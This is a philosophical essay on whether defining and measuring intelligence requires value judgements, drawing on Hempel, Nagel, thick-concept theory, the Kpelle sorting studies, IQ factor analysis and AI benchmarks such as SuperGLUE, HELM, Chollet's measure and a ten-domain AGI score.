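We also have to decide which predictions matter. A man who spends his life in a dark, silent room can predict almost everything he will experience. Critics of the theory that brains work by reducing errors in prediction call this the dark-room problem. Testing everybody on the same questions could solve it, but someone has to choose the questions. Suppose one forecaster is right about rain 95 per cent of the time and about landslides 60 per cent of the time, while another is right 80 per cent of the time about each. If half the questions are about rain and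 half about landslides, the second forecaster scores higher, by 80 per cent to 77.5. If four in five are about rain, the first scores higher, by 88 per cent to 80. People who live below an unstable slope have a good reason to prefer the second forecaster, but that reason depends on what a landslide would do to them, which the accuracy of the forecasts doesn't measure.

Chen reports David Gamez's proposal to treat an AI system's output as its prediction. If the system has only one goal, predicting accurately is the same as achieving the goal. For example, a program that labels photographs succeeds whenever it predicts the right label. But a person chose that goal by choosing the labels. Chen also doubts that the proposal works for systems that have several goals or create new ones.

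Chen's main objection is that prediction has too little connection with action. Suppose two people predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. A definition based on prediction alone treats them as equally intelligent, although one gets wet. Similarly, someone may know she will be late and still not walk any faster. The definition would also count a weather-forecasting system as intelligent, which he thinks is a mistake.

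The umbrella example is less decisive than it looks. The person without an umbrella may enjoy the rain, or may think a light shower isn't worth carrying one for. To call his behaviour unintelligent, we have to assume he wants to stay dry, and that assumption supplies an A. Someone who defends prediction could also accept that the forecasting system is intelligent about the weather and nothing else. Most people don't use the word that way, but a scientific definition can depart from common usage if it is useful enough.

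Chen prefers to change the definition. He proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. He includes predictions people work out in advance, such as a plan for reaching a museum in an unfamiliar city, and immediate ones, such as seeing that a truck is about to hit them. The benefit has to result from the prediction. The dim man who says "no" in the thirteenth round and survives gets no credit, because he didn't foresee the shot.

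This excludes lucky successes and explains why we value foresight, but it requires us to say what counts as a benefit. Chen writes that an intelligent subject chooses the action that leads to a "better state", which is what A measures. If the benefit is survival, the cockroach again does well, because it foresees an attack from a movement of the air and lives. If the benefit is getting whatever the subject wants, a subject with easy wishes will do well. Someone who uses a correct forecast to warn her neighbours, and then drowns while helping them, has benefited them but not herself, unless their safety was what she wanted.

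Without the requirement of benefit, the observer only has to choose how to score accuracy and which questions to ask. These choices are technical if she just wants to know how well someone predicts a given kind of event, such as landslides, though her reasons for caring about landslides may be ethical. Requiring benefit brings in ethics directly if "benefit" means that someone's life goes better, because the observer then has to decide what makes a life go well. A biologist can avoid this by defining benefit as leaving more offspring, and can then say that a tapeworm benefits without thinking this good.

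## Whether choosing a measure is a value judgement

Someone who studies people can be as detached as a biologist who studies tapeworms. Suppose a criminologist wants to know how burglars choose houses. For A, she takes the average value of the goods a burglar steals in a night, minus £20,000 multiplied by his chance of arrest. Frank averages £900 with a 1 per cent chance of arrest, so he scores 700. Len averages £1,500 with a 5 per cent chance, so he scores 500 and is the worse burglar by this measure.

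The criminologist has chosen a measure and scored two men by it. She hasn't endorsed the measure, which would mean believing that a high score is worth achieving. Frank does endorse it, and he is teaching his nephew the trade. When Goertzel wrote in *Structure of Intelligence* that one inevitably arrives at a value judgement, he didn't distinguish between scoring by a measure, choosing it and endorsing it, and these may not all involve a value judgement.

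### Scoring by a stated measure

Winkless and Browning's definition mentions appropriate behaviour but doesn't specify what the behaviour is appropriate for. Carl Hempel's instrumental judgements, described in *Science and Human Values* (1960), do specify this. They state that an action is good, or appropriate, for reaching a certain goal. We can restate them without moral words, as claims that the action will probably bring about the goal, or that the goal probably won't come about without it. For example, doctors can test whether a large dose of morphine would end the suffering of a patient with an incurable illness, but not whether ending his suffering matters more than prolonging his life. The second question calls for a categorical judgement, which states that something is good, or better than something else, without making this conditional on a goal.

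Hempel imagined asking for advice from a being, described by the French mathematician Laplace, that knows every law of nature and everything happening in the universe. It could tell us exactly what would follow from each of our options, but we would still have to decide which of those futures was best.

Ernest Nagel (1961), in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, drew a similar distinction with an example from biology. An anaemic animal has fewer red blood cells than normal and is less able to keep its temperature steady. A vet who says that a dog is anaemic compares its blood with a standard, and Nagel called this a characterising value judgement. If she adds that anaemia is bad, she makes an appraising value judgement. She can make the first judgement without the second, but she can't consistently deplore the dog's anaemia unless she can establish that the dog is anaemic.

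Hempel's instrumental judgements, Nagel's characterising judgements and the burglars' scores are all relative judgements. Such judgements can be difficult. The normal number of red cells varies with an animal's age and the altitude at which it lives, so two vets may disagree about whether a borderline case is anaemia. Their disagreement is about how to apply a vague standard, and they could settle it by agreeing on a more exact one, without either changing her mind about whether anaemia is bad.

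A measure also needs a rule for dealing with chance. Suppose Frank can rob a house that certainly contains £500, or one that is equally likely to contain £1,200 or nothing, with the same risk of arrest. The uncertain house is worth £600 on average, but the other guarantees him something. Hempel noted that decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, that these often lead to different choices, and that preferring one may reflect caution or optimism. The criminologist's measure uses averages, so by that measure Frank should choose the uncertain house. If she had specified only that burglars want money, the appropriate choice would be unclear.

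A more serious objection concerns how much evidence scoring requires. In another of Nagel's examples, an experimenter tests a batch of medicine on a hundred guinea pigs, and three become gravely ill. People may die if she wrongly concludes that the medicine is safe, and the manufacturer loses money if she wrongly concludes that it is toxic. She can't make both errors as rare as she likes, so she has to decide which would be worse. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) concluded from cases like this that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work.

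The same problem can arise with A. Suppose an engineer builds a robot to find people in collapsed buildings, A is the proportion it finds, and she wants to know whether A is more than 90 per cent. If the robot found exactly 90 per cent in the long run, it would succeed in all of 20 trials about 12 per cent of the time, but in all of 50 trials only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Twenty trials might be enough for an article in a hobby magazine, but she should want more if a rescue service is going to rely on the robot.

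In *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Franco describes a dispute about what follows from this. Isaac Levi argued that someone can accept a hypothesis as true and still be unwilling to act on it, so the consequences of acting needn't affect what scientists accept. James Leach replied that a belief disposes people to act, so the consequences of acting on a false belief help determine whether it is reasonable to hold it. Franco sides with Leach. But even if Leach is right, the consequences affect only when the engineer is entitled to say that the robot finds more than 90 per cent, not whether it does. She can always report just that it succeeded in 50 trials out of 50.

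### Choosing a definition for its usefulness

People often argue that science can't be free of values because scientists have to choose what to study. Nagel accepted that scientists make this choice, but didn't think it prevented objective research. A physiologist may study how the body keeps its temperature constant because the subject interests her, and an economist may study what sustains a free market because he values free markets, but both can still assess the evidence fairly.

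However, choosing a measure can affect the results, whereas choosing a topic doesn't. A body has the same temperature whether or not a physiologist studies it. But if the criminologist had put the cost of an arrest at £5,000 instead of £20,000, Len would have scored 1,250 and Frank only 850. She would mislead readers if she then said only that Len was the better burglar. If she states the cost she assumed, both rankings are correct, because they answer different questions.

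Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one. One of his examples was the concept of a fish, which once included whales in everyday use. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because it let them make a greater number of general statements about the animals it covered, not because they had discovered that the old one was false. For Carnap, an explication can't be true or false, only more or less satisfactory. The new concept should be exact, similar to the old one, and fruitful, meaning that it leads to many general laws or theorems. It should also be as simple as these requirements allow.

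These requirements can conflict. Frosini's definition of intelligence as the length of a life is exact and simple, and it led to a theorem, but it seems to rank a sequoia above a human. Legg and Hutter's measure is closer to what people mean by intelligence, but nobody can calculate it exactly. Carnap gave no rule for weighing similarity against fruitfulness, so two researchers who know the same facts can reasonably choose different definitions.

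Whether choosing a measure is a value judgement depends partly on what counts as one. Putnam (2004) argues in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that scientists make value judgements whenever they call a theory simple, coherent or reasonable. Hempel would have said that these standards are instrumental, because they serve the aim of building up reliable, extensive and well-organised information about the world. On his view, people who wanted a comforting picture of the world would need different standards. Both could agree that the researcher here is valuing the definition. Frosini can think his definition is elegant without thinking that it is good when things last a long time.

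Usefulness can also bring in values that aren't scientific, because a definition has to be useful to somebody. An insurance company would be content with a measure based on the price of stolen goods. A charity for victims of crime might want one that counts distress, so that a £200 ring that belonged to someone's dead mother counts for more than a £1,000 television. The charity's reason is ethical, but it doesn't think burglars ought to cause distress. It measures distress because it hopes the scores will fall, just as doctors measure how fast a virus spreads because they want to stop it. So someone who chooses a measure for ethical reasons may still think it would be terrible for anything to score highly on it.

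This changes when people use a measure to decide what to produce. A farmer who breeds from the highest-scoring dogs is trying to raise the scores of the next generation, so she must think this worth doing, at least as a means to something else. The same is true of an engineer who trains a program to maximise A. Somebody else may use the same measure only for research, so we can't tell from its formula whether someone endorses it.

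### The argument that intelligence is a thick concept

The criminologist could avoid some of these questions by calling her numbers "burglary scores". If she calls them measures of intelligence, she uses a word that people normally use as praise. Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, and "cruel" is a standard example. Calling someone cruel condemns him and, unlike calling him bad, also describes what he does, such as enjoying other people's suffering.

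In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that intelligence is a thick concept too, so every definition of it is value-laden. In their view, judging a system's intelligence partly means judging how desirable its behaviour is. Anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which kinds of behaviour to include, and so decides which kinds deserve this form of praise. For example, a definition of human-level AI that leaves out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. They don't consider this a flaw, but they want people to state their values openly and to give more of the public a say in which values prevail.

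Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces what people have used the concept of intelligence for through history. Plato proposed that philosophers should rule because of their mental gifts. A generation later, Aristotle used differences in the capacity to reason to defend the existing social order, in which free men ruled over women and slaves. For most of the next two thousand years, Europeans tended to value piety above mental ability, and kings claimed to rule by inheritance or the will of God. The argument that mental ability justifies rule became popular again when Europeans needed to justify conquering other peoples. The Victorian cleric Frederic Farrar wrote that some of these peoples had added nothing to human knowledge. According to the historian Michael Adas, whom Cave quotes, people used this supposed backwardness to justify even the extermination of the Tasmanians.

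In 1869 Francis Galton argued in *Hereditary Genius* that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. He later coined the word "eugenics", and he wanted to discourage the poor from having children because he thought them intellectually inferior. During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham, one of the psychologists, used the results in 1923 to rank what he called the Nordic race above other Europeans and above black Americans. His work contributed to stricter immigration laws, which kept many Jews out of the United States while Nazism was gaining strength. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

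Cave argues that the word "intelligence" carries this history whether or not general intelligence is a sound scientific concept, and he takes no position on whether it is. The history shows that people have moved from judgements about mental ability to judgements about who should rule and who should have children, but it doesn't show that the first kind of judgement contains the second. Aristotle needed two premises, that some people are less able to reason and that such people ought to obey, and someone could accept the first while rejecting the second. Similarly, an army that gave every command to tall men might make "tall" a term of praise, but this wouldn't change how height is measured.

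Cave's history shows that approval can distort the choice of a measure. If a high score entitles people to power, those who already have power are likely to favour a measure on which they do well. Aristotle worked with his mind and placed people who did so above people who worked with their hands. A researcher may sincerely believe she chose a definition only because it was exact and fruitful, and still have overlooked equally good definitions that would have ranked her lower. A project description from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence warns that values can go unnoticed in scientific theories and methods, and so gain the authority of science.

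### Whether the word itself expresses approval

Nagel anticipated the argument from thick concepts. He agreed that someone who calls an attitude mercenary or an act cruel usually disapproves of it. But a physicist who calls a pump inefficient usually disapproves of it too, and nobody concludes that physics can't separate facts from values. We can restate the physicist's remark as a claim about how much energy the pump wastes. Nagel admitted that doing this for every loaded word in the social sciences would be tedious and often difficult, but he thought the difficulty was practical.

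The two might be even easier to separate if approval isn't part of the word's meaning in the first place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* lists this "location question" among the main problems about thick concepts. The question is whether evaluation is inherent in the concepts, perhaps as part of what the words mean, or comes only from how people use the words. Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* that it comes from use. A reviewer of the book explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that a word like "lewd" may come to be used only by people who disapprove of sexual display. Once everybody knows this, hearers assume that anyone who says "lewd" disapproves. "Intelligent" could work similarly. We hear it mostly in compliments and letters of recommendation, so we take it as praise unless something suggests otherwise.

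Phrases such as "an intelligent crime" seem to show that approval isn't part of what "intelligent" means, since a detective can describe a robbery that way without approving of it. But Väyrynen (2011), in *Thick Concepts and Variability*, shows that examples of this kind can't settle the question. He discusses a complaint that the master of an Oxford college was frugal. Frugality is normally a virtue, but a master's main job is to be generous to guests. Someone who thinks that the praise comes only from how the word is used can say that it suggests blame in this setting. Someone who thinks that "frugal" always expresses praise can reply that the speaker still praises the master's character and only implies that he is bad at his job. A third possibility is that the word's meaning includes an evaluation, but the context determines whether it is favourable.

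All these explanations also work for the intelligent crime. The detective may be giving a neutral description, or she may be praising the planning while condemning the robbery, just as someone can call arsenic a good poison without recommending its use. "Good" is plainly a word of praise, so a word's use in such a phrase doesn't show that it isn't evaluative. The example does show that someone can call a thing intelligent without approving of it overall. If the detective is praising anything, she is praising how well the robbers did by the standards of robbery, which is a relative judgement.

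The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* discusses a stronger objection to separating description from evaluation, John McDowell's "disentangling" argument. The acts that people call cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without understanding why people condemn them. If so, the outsider could not use a neutral description to decide whether to call a new act cruel. Perhaps intelligence is like this, and no formula for A could pick out exactly the actions that people call intelligent.

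This would make it harder to write a measure that matches ordinary use, but an explication only needs to be similar to the old concept. Once someone has written the measure down, people can apply it regardless of their own values. People can also understand an evaluation without sharing it. For example, the Kpelle adults sorted the twenty objects as a stupid person would, and did it well, although they thought that way of sorting was stupid.

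Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, try to separate description from evaluation in their own definition. They state five conditions on how a system is organised, including that it combines information from different senses and can form new structures of knowledge. They say the conditions are not evaluative, because whether a system meets them doesn't depend on anyone's approval. They accept that the label "True Intelligence" is evaluative, since it implies that other systems aren't truly intelligent. They describe the definition as a stipulation, not an account of what the word has always meant.

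They are right about the conditions. Saying that a system can't form new structures of knowledge only describes it. The label adds that the system falls short, which none of the conditions implies. But they also offer the definition as a guide to what AI researchers should build. To follow that advice, researchers have to think such systems are worth building, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard whether they are as a political and social question. A neutral name, such as "five-condition system", would remove the praise but leave that question unanswered.

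### A comparison with health

Philosophers of medicine have had a similar dispute about health. In the 1970s Christopher Boorse proposed a definition meant to be free of values. On his account, a person has a disease if some part of the body or mind performs its function less efficiently than is typical for people of the same age and sex. Functions are contributions to survival and reproduction. A man who never wants children may be glad to be sterile, but he still has a disease in Boorse's sense, and whether doctors should treat it is a separate question.

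Elselijn Kingma objected in 2007 that the facts don't determine which people to compare. If we compare a heavy drinker only with other heavy drinkers, his damaged liver may be typical. Boorse groups people by age and sex but not by how much they drink, and Kingma argued that Boorse can't justify this without values or a prior idea of who is healthy. Jerome Wakefield suggested in 1992 that a disorder is a harmful failure of function, where facts determine whether something has failed and social values determine whether the failure is harmful.

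Franco (2024), in *A Historical Perspective on Values*, reports that Herbert Feigl suggested we can turn value terms into factual ones by stipulating definitions for them, as medicine does with "healthy". No experiment can show that such a definition is correct, and other definitions are possible, but judgements that use it are factual.

A stipulated definition can also protect people from a loaded word. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. By Boorse's definition he was wrong, because wanting to escape from slavery doesn't mean that any part of the mind is failing to perform its function. Even someone who shares Cartwright's opinion of slavery can check this. Fixing a measure of intelligence before seeing who does well by it similarly protects researchers from their own prejudices. But Boorse's definition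 requires a choice of which people to compare, and A likewise requires somebody to decide which environments to include.

### Whether appropriateness is subjective

Right after calling appropriateness "intrinsically subjective", Goertzel wrote that unpredictability is "relative as well". This suggests that by "subjective" he may have meant only that what is appropriate depends on a standard. If so, he was right, but it doesn't follow that appropriateness is a matter of opinion. Whether a coat fits depends on who is wearing it, but a tailor can still be wrong about the fit. The criminologist can likewise be wrong about Frank's score.

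Goertzel may instead have meant that appropriateness depends on somebody's feelings. This is true of some measures. If A is how much a visitor enjoys browsing in a library, nobody can calculate it without knowing about her state of mind. But whether she enjoyed the visit is a matter of fact, and a friend who insists that she was bored may be mistaken. Other measures, such as the number of days a bird survives, don't depend on feelings.

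The word could also mean that no choice of standard is better than any other. The Kpelle experiment doesn't establish this, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer. Hempel didn't believe it, although he thought that science can't prove any categorical judgement. He pointed out that the claim that every system of values is as good as every other is itself a categorical judgement, so on his view science can't prove it either.

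Someone who only chooses a measure or uses it to score may never need to judge whether a high score is good. If she endorses the measure, she does make a value judgement. Whether that judgement is subjective depends on what value judgements are, which philosophers disagree about. Their main theories give different accounts of Frank's belief that a high burglary score is worth achieving.

Moral realists hold that some value judgements are true whatever anybody thinks. On this view, Frank may be mistaken, as he might be about what is in a safe. Realists disagree about what makes these judgements true. In 1903 G. E. Moore argued that goodness is a simple property that we can't define in terms of facts about nature. Even if we learn that something gives pleasure or helps a species survive, or any other fact about it, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If Moore was right, no score can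 amount to goodness, but someone who endorses a measure can still be right or wrong to do so.

Other realists, called naturalists, think that some facts do settle questions of value. In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that a remark caused offence by showing a lack of respect can't deny that it was rude, even though "rude" expresses disapproval. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Alexander used naturalism against Nagel, arguing that if facts can entail appraisals, then some characterising judgements commit people to appraising ones. But Alexander also thought that scientists can do their job without drawing those conclusions. And a high score on a measure could entail that something is good only if the measure captures what is good, which the value of stolen goods does not.

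Expressivists think that value judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts. In 1937 C. L. Stevenson argued that someone who calls a thing good expresses approval of it and invites others to share that approval. Frank and his sister could agree about everything burglary does to its victims and still disagree about whether to teach it to her son. Stevenson called this a disagreement in interest, as opposed to belief. Learning more facts can help to resolve such a disagreement, since Frank might change his mind if he met a victim, but it won't always do so.

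This theory comes closest to making endorsement subjective, and Franco argues that the cases Hempel and Nagel made for value-free science relied on views like it. But it doesn't imply that burglary is fine if Frank approves of it. Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, points out that saying Frank's approval makes burglary fine is itself a moral claim, which expressivists can reject like anyone else. They disapprove of burglary even in an imagined case where everybody approves of it, so they can say it would be wrong in that case too.

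Constructivists think that value judgements can be correct, but that their correctness depends on a point of view or a procedure, not on facts that exist independently of anyone who values things. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. People who might turn out to be householders would hardly choose to encourage burglary, so Frank's judgement fails this test whatever he wants. Sharon Street thinks that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from the rest of their own values. On her account, Frank is mistaken if he also cares deeply about his neighbours' peace of mind, but not if burglary fits everything else he values. Only some versions of constructivism therefore make endorsement relative to the individual.

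The fact that choosing a measure requires a value judgement doesn't by itself imply that the choice is subjective. That conclusion needs a further premise, that no value judgement is better supported than its rivals. Putnam's argument about science makes this premise hard to accept. If calling one theory more reasonable than another is a value judgement, and all value judgements are subjective, then preferring modern astronomy to astrology is also subjective. A critic can reply that scientific values are a special case, because theories that meet them tend to make successful predictions. But we need scientific standards to decide which predictions succeeded and how much that success should count.

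Experience may also bear on value judgements outside science. Elizabeth Anderson criticises earlier philosophers for not explaining how particular observations can support or undermine particular value judgements. For example, a woman might give up her friends to become famous, then find fame tedious and miss them. Her experience counts against her earlier view of what was worth pursuing, though it is hard to say exactly how much, and someone else might enjoy the same life.

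Hempel thought that every justification has to stop at some judgement that we accept without further argument, much as Goertzel held that the search for A ends in a value judgement. But he added that the stopping place can change. A city council choosing between better housing and a new theatre must value one above the other when it votes, but it can reverse that judgement the following year. Hempel compared this with science, where researchers accept some observations as reliable enough to test a theory, but can recheck them if they have reason to doubt them.

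## Finding the measure inside an existing test of intelligence

When a city council votes for housing over a theatre, everyone can see which it valued more. People who design intelligence tests also choose what counts as success, but they often publish only the tasks and the scores. We can usually work out their A by asking five questions about the test:

1. What earns points?
2. How did the designers select the tasks?
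3. How do they weight the results and combine them?
4. Which outcome outside the test do they use to validate the score, meaning to show that it measures something that matters?
5. Who would reject that outcome as a sign of success?

We then change one of the designers' choices, keep the rest, and rank the same people or machines again. Suppose a restaurant tests cooks by how many onions they can chop in ten minutes, and defends the test by saying that the fastest choppers serve the most meals. A customer who cares about taste would reject meals served as the outcome that matters. If the restaurant scored the cooks' soup instead, the customer would have little to complain about if the same cook came first, but a different winner would show that the ranking depended on a choice the restaurant ought to defend.

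### The Kpelle sorting study

Goertzel's version of the Kpelle experiment is less precise than the best account of it. In *Structure of Intelligence*, he credits the study to Cole, Gay and Sharp, and writes as if a whole group of Kpelle adults had sorted the objects the way a stupid person would. The book he cites, *The Cultural Context of Learning and Thinking* (Cole, Gay et al., 1971), has a fourth author, Joseph Glick. The psychologist Sylvia Scribner, who also worked among the Kpelle, describes the experiment in *Situating the experiment in cross-cultural research* (1976) and credits it to a 1969 work by Glick.

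Glick showed Kpelle rice farmers some familiar objects and told them to group the ones that belonged together. Most farmers grouped the objects by use or appearance rather than by categories such as food and tools. When he asked why, many replied that a clever person would sort them this way, and that it made "Kpelle sense". Glick then asked a subject to group the objects as a stupid person might, and the subject sorted them perfectly by category.

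Scribner calls this anecdotal, and in her account only one person did the foolish sorting. Later versions attribute it to a group. In a passage from Malcolm Gladwell's 2007 *New Yorker* article, which Shields (2008) quotes in *How Would a Fool Do It?*, the frustrated researchers ask a group of tribesmen how a fool would do it, and the tribesmen immediately re-sort everything. One farmer's answer doesn't show what most Kpelle adults would have done, but it does show that someone who is able to group objects by category may choose not to because he thinks it would be silly.

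Other investigators had taken results like Glick's as a sign of poor conceptual thinking, though Glick himself wasn't scoring anyone's intelligence. In effect, they gave points for sorting by category. By that rule, the farmer scored badly when he tried to be clever and perfectly when he tried to be stupid. Giving points for sorting by use would reverse his two scores.

We can try this with figures from a later experiment. In *Developmental Aspects of Categorized Recall in a West African Society*, Scribner (1974) asked each of 48 Kpelle children to group 25 objects from five categories (food, utensils, clothes, sewing materials and hunting things) in any way that made Kpelle sense. Once a child had made the same groups twice in a row, the experimenter covered the objects and asked the child to remember them. The table shows how closely the groups matched the five categories, and how far the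 children kept to their own groups when they recalled the objects. Higher numbers mean a closer match.

| Children | Sorting by category | Recalling by own groups |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 6–8, not at school | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Aged 6–8, at school | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Aged 10–14, not at school | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Aged 10–14, at school | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Only the older schoolchildren sorted by category more than they would have by chance. But all the children used their own groups to organise their memories, and Scribner found no reliable effect of age or schooling on how much they did so. An examiner who scored only the sorting by category would miss this and conclude that the other children couldn't organise things well. The two middle rows of the table change order between the two measures, though with twelve children in each row this could easily be luck.

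The form of the question can matter as much as the scoring. In her 1976 essay, Scribner describes giving Kpelle villagers logic problems like this one: all stores in Kpelleland are in a town, and Mr Ukatu has a store in Kpelleland, so is his store in a town? In earlier research, villagers had done no better than chance on such problems. After they had practised some, she asked them to make up a similar one. A tailor offered this: you see your son up a palm tree cutting nuts, you go off to cook, and you hear a sound. How can you find out whether a nut fell or your son did?

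The tailor's problem requires reasoning but has several good answers. It resembles traditional Kpelle riddles, in which the winner is whoever argues most persuasively. Scribner suggested that villagers might have treated her logic problems as riddles, and so paid little attention to whether they answered yes or no. If so, an examiner who recorded only the yes or no was ignoring the arguments they had worked on.

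### IQ tests and the general factor

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon produced the first IQ test in 1905 to help schools identify children with learning difficulties. Modern tests have up to fifteen kinds of task, such as defining words, solving visual puzzles and repeating a series of digits. A candidate earns points for answers that match the examiner's key.

People who do well on one of these tasks tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, *g*, which psychologists calculate from the correlations between tasks. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they show no tendency to rise or fall together. Suppose the correlations are 0.56 between vocabulary and puzzles, 0.48 between vocabulary and digits, and 0.42 between puzzles and digits. If one factor accounts for all three, each correlation is the product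 of the two tasks' correlations with that factor. The values that fit are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for digits. For example, 0.8 × 0.7 is 0.56. Squaring each value gives the share of the variation in people's scores on that task that the factor accounts for, which is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 for puzzles and 36 for digits.

*g* is therefore a pattern in the scores of a group of people. A single ability in the brain could explain the pattern, but so could other causes.

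Some psychologists think that *g* lets them study intelligence without making value judgements. According to *Making Intelligence* by Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham recommend *g* because its boundaries are a matter of "statistical observation". This defence is reasonable as far as the calculation goes, since a psychologist who disliked visual puzzles would still get 0.56. She also wouldn't have to decide how much each task is worth, because she could weight each one by how closely it is related to *g*.

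But she can calculate correlations only between tasks that somebody put in the test. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite a long-standing worry among psychologists that *g* may differ from one set of tasks to another. If a designer replaced the visual puzzles with two more tests of vocabulary, the factor would probably be closer to verbal skill, and people who are good with words would move up the ranking.

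Good evidence suggests that this worry is often exaggerated. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported that three different sets of tests, taken by the same adults, gave general factors that correlated almost perfectly. So the choice of mental tests may matter little, as long as they are varied. But psychologists had designed all three sets as mental tests, so the result doesn't show whether to include settling a quarrel, tracking an animal or winning a riddle contest. We can't decide that by checking whether these abilities correlate with existing tests unless we assume that the existing tests are the right ones.

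Psychologists also have to explain why *g* is worth measuring. They usually answer that it predicts people's performance at school and work, and their health. Arthur Jensen held that a mental test is valid if it helps predict performance in "a larger, more important sphere of activity". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that these outcomes count as important because people value them.

Cole and colleagues interviewed a Kpelle student whose experience shows how someone might reject school success as the outcome. He had spent a year in the traditional initiation school, where he learned many things and became a man in the eyes of his people. When he returned to the government school, he found that "my mind had fallen back into ignorance", and he struggled to keep up with the fourth grade. This bothered him because he wanted a Western education, but an elder who thought initiation was the more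 important schooling could say the year had gone very well.

Suppose a test has two parts, one about words and one about machines. Ines scores 80 and 50, and Pavel scores 50 and 75. If the designers can best predict school marks by giving words 70 per cent of the weight, Ines gets 71 and Pavel 57.5. To predict who will become a good mechanic, they might give words only 30 per cent, and then Pavel leads by 67.5 to 59. A school and a garage can each choose the weights that suit them without thinking that marks or repairs matter most in life. But someone who calls one of these totals "intelligence" and uses it for both purposes has to give a further reason for preferring it.

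Using a test score to make decisions can also help make the score's prediction come true. For much of the twentieth century, British schools used intelligence tests to decide which children would get a longer and more academic education. If children with high scores get better teaching, they will tend to do better later, which makes the test look like a good predictor even if the teaching made the difference. To find out how much the test itself predicts, we would need to compare children who had different scores but the same opportunities.

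### Where values enter a benchmark

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that values enter benchmarks and IQ tests at the same points: when designers choose and weight the tasks, when they decide what would validate the scores, and when the scores influence what people do next. They treat intelligence as a thick concept, but their account of these choices doesn't depend on that.

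SuperGLUE and HELM are benchmarks for language models. SuperGLUE's designers averaged the results of eight language tasks to measure general progress. HELM's designers included a task on detecting toxic language, and said they chose tasks partly for their importance to society. One model could easily rank above another on SuperGLUE and below it on HELM.

Validation involves a similar choice. Researchers often test a program on examples from the same collection they used to train it. To find out whether it works in other settings, they have to choose which settings to test. A program that recognises abusive messages from Americans may do badly on messages from Nigerians, and its designers must decide whether that counts as a failure.

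Scores also affect which research gets money and attention. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which work by updating probabilities, would do if researchers had put as much effort into them as into neural networks. When neural networks lead on popular benchmarks, they attract more of that effort, so they are likely to keep leading.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li conclude that designers can't avoid relying on ethical values, which they define broadly as considerations about what is worth doing or bringing about. This seems right when designers choose tasks to encourage a certain kind of research, but it is less clear that it holds for every choice. They cite a criticism that the designers of benchmarks like SuperGLUE picked tasks largely because they were convenient. A designer who does this need not have judged that those tasks are the ones worth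 testing. We can still criticise the designer for not thinking about it, and the choice has ethical consequences even though nobody made it for ethical reasons.

At least one measure has an explicit place for such values. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

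Intelligence = the average, over a set of tasks, of ω × D / (P + E)

D is how far the system has to generalise beyond what it has met before. P is the relevant knowledge its makers built in, and E is the experience it needs. A system therefore scores higher if it generalises further with less built-in knowledge and experience. The weight ω (omega) is how much we value skill at the task, whereas Legg and Hutter's weights depend on the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. As with Goertzel's weights for goals, anyone who uses ω has to write it down, and changing it can change which system ranks first.

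### Ten abilities with equal weights

*A Definition of AGI* by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. It reports scores of 27 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 57 per cent for GPT-5 (2025).

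| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over decades by analysing how people's scores on different tests correlate. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that because the list already existed, nobody can see a favourite model do badly on a domain and then drop that domain without announcing the change. But the theory doesn't determine how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them, or what score to require.

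Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth. We can check how much this matters by recalculating their results with other weights.

| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains, 10% each | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged, nine equal domains | 28% | 61% |
| Half for memory storage, the rest shared equally | 15% | 32% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics only | 60% | 97% |
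| Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed only | 23% | 23% |

The second row is a realistic alternative. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) shows, an influential list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. Splitting it in two doubles its weight, which lowers GPT-5's score by about four points.

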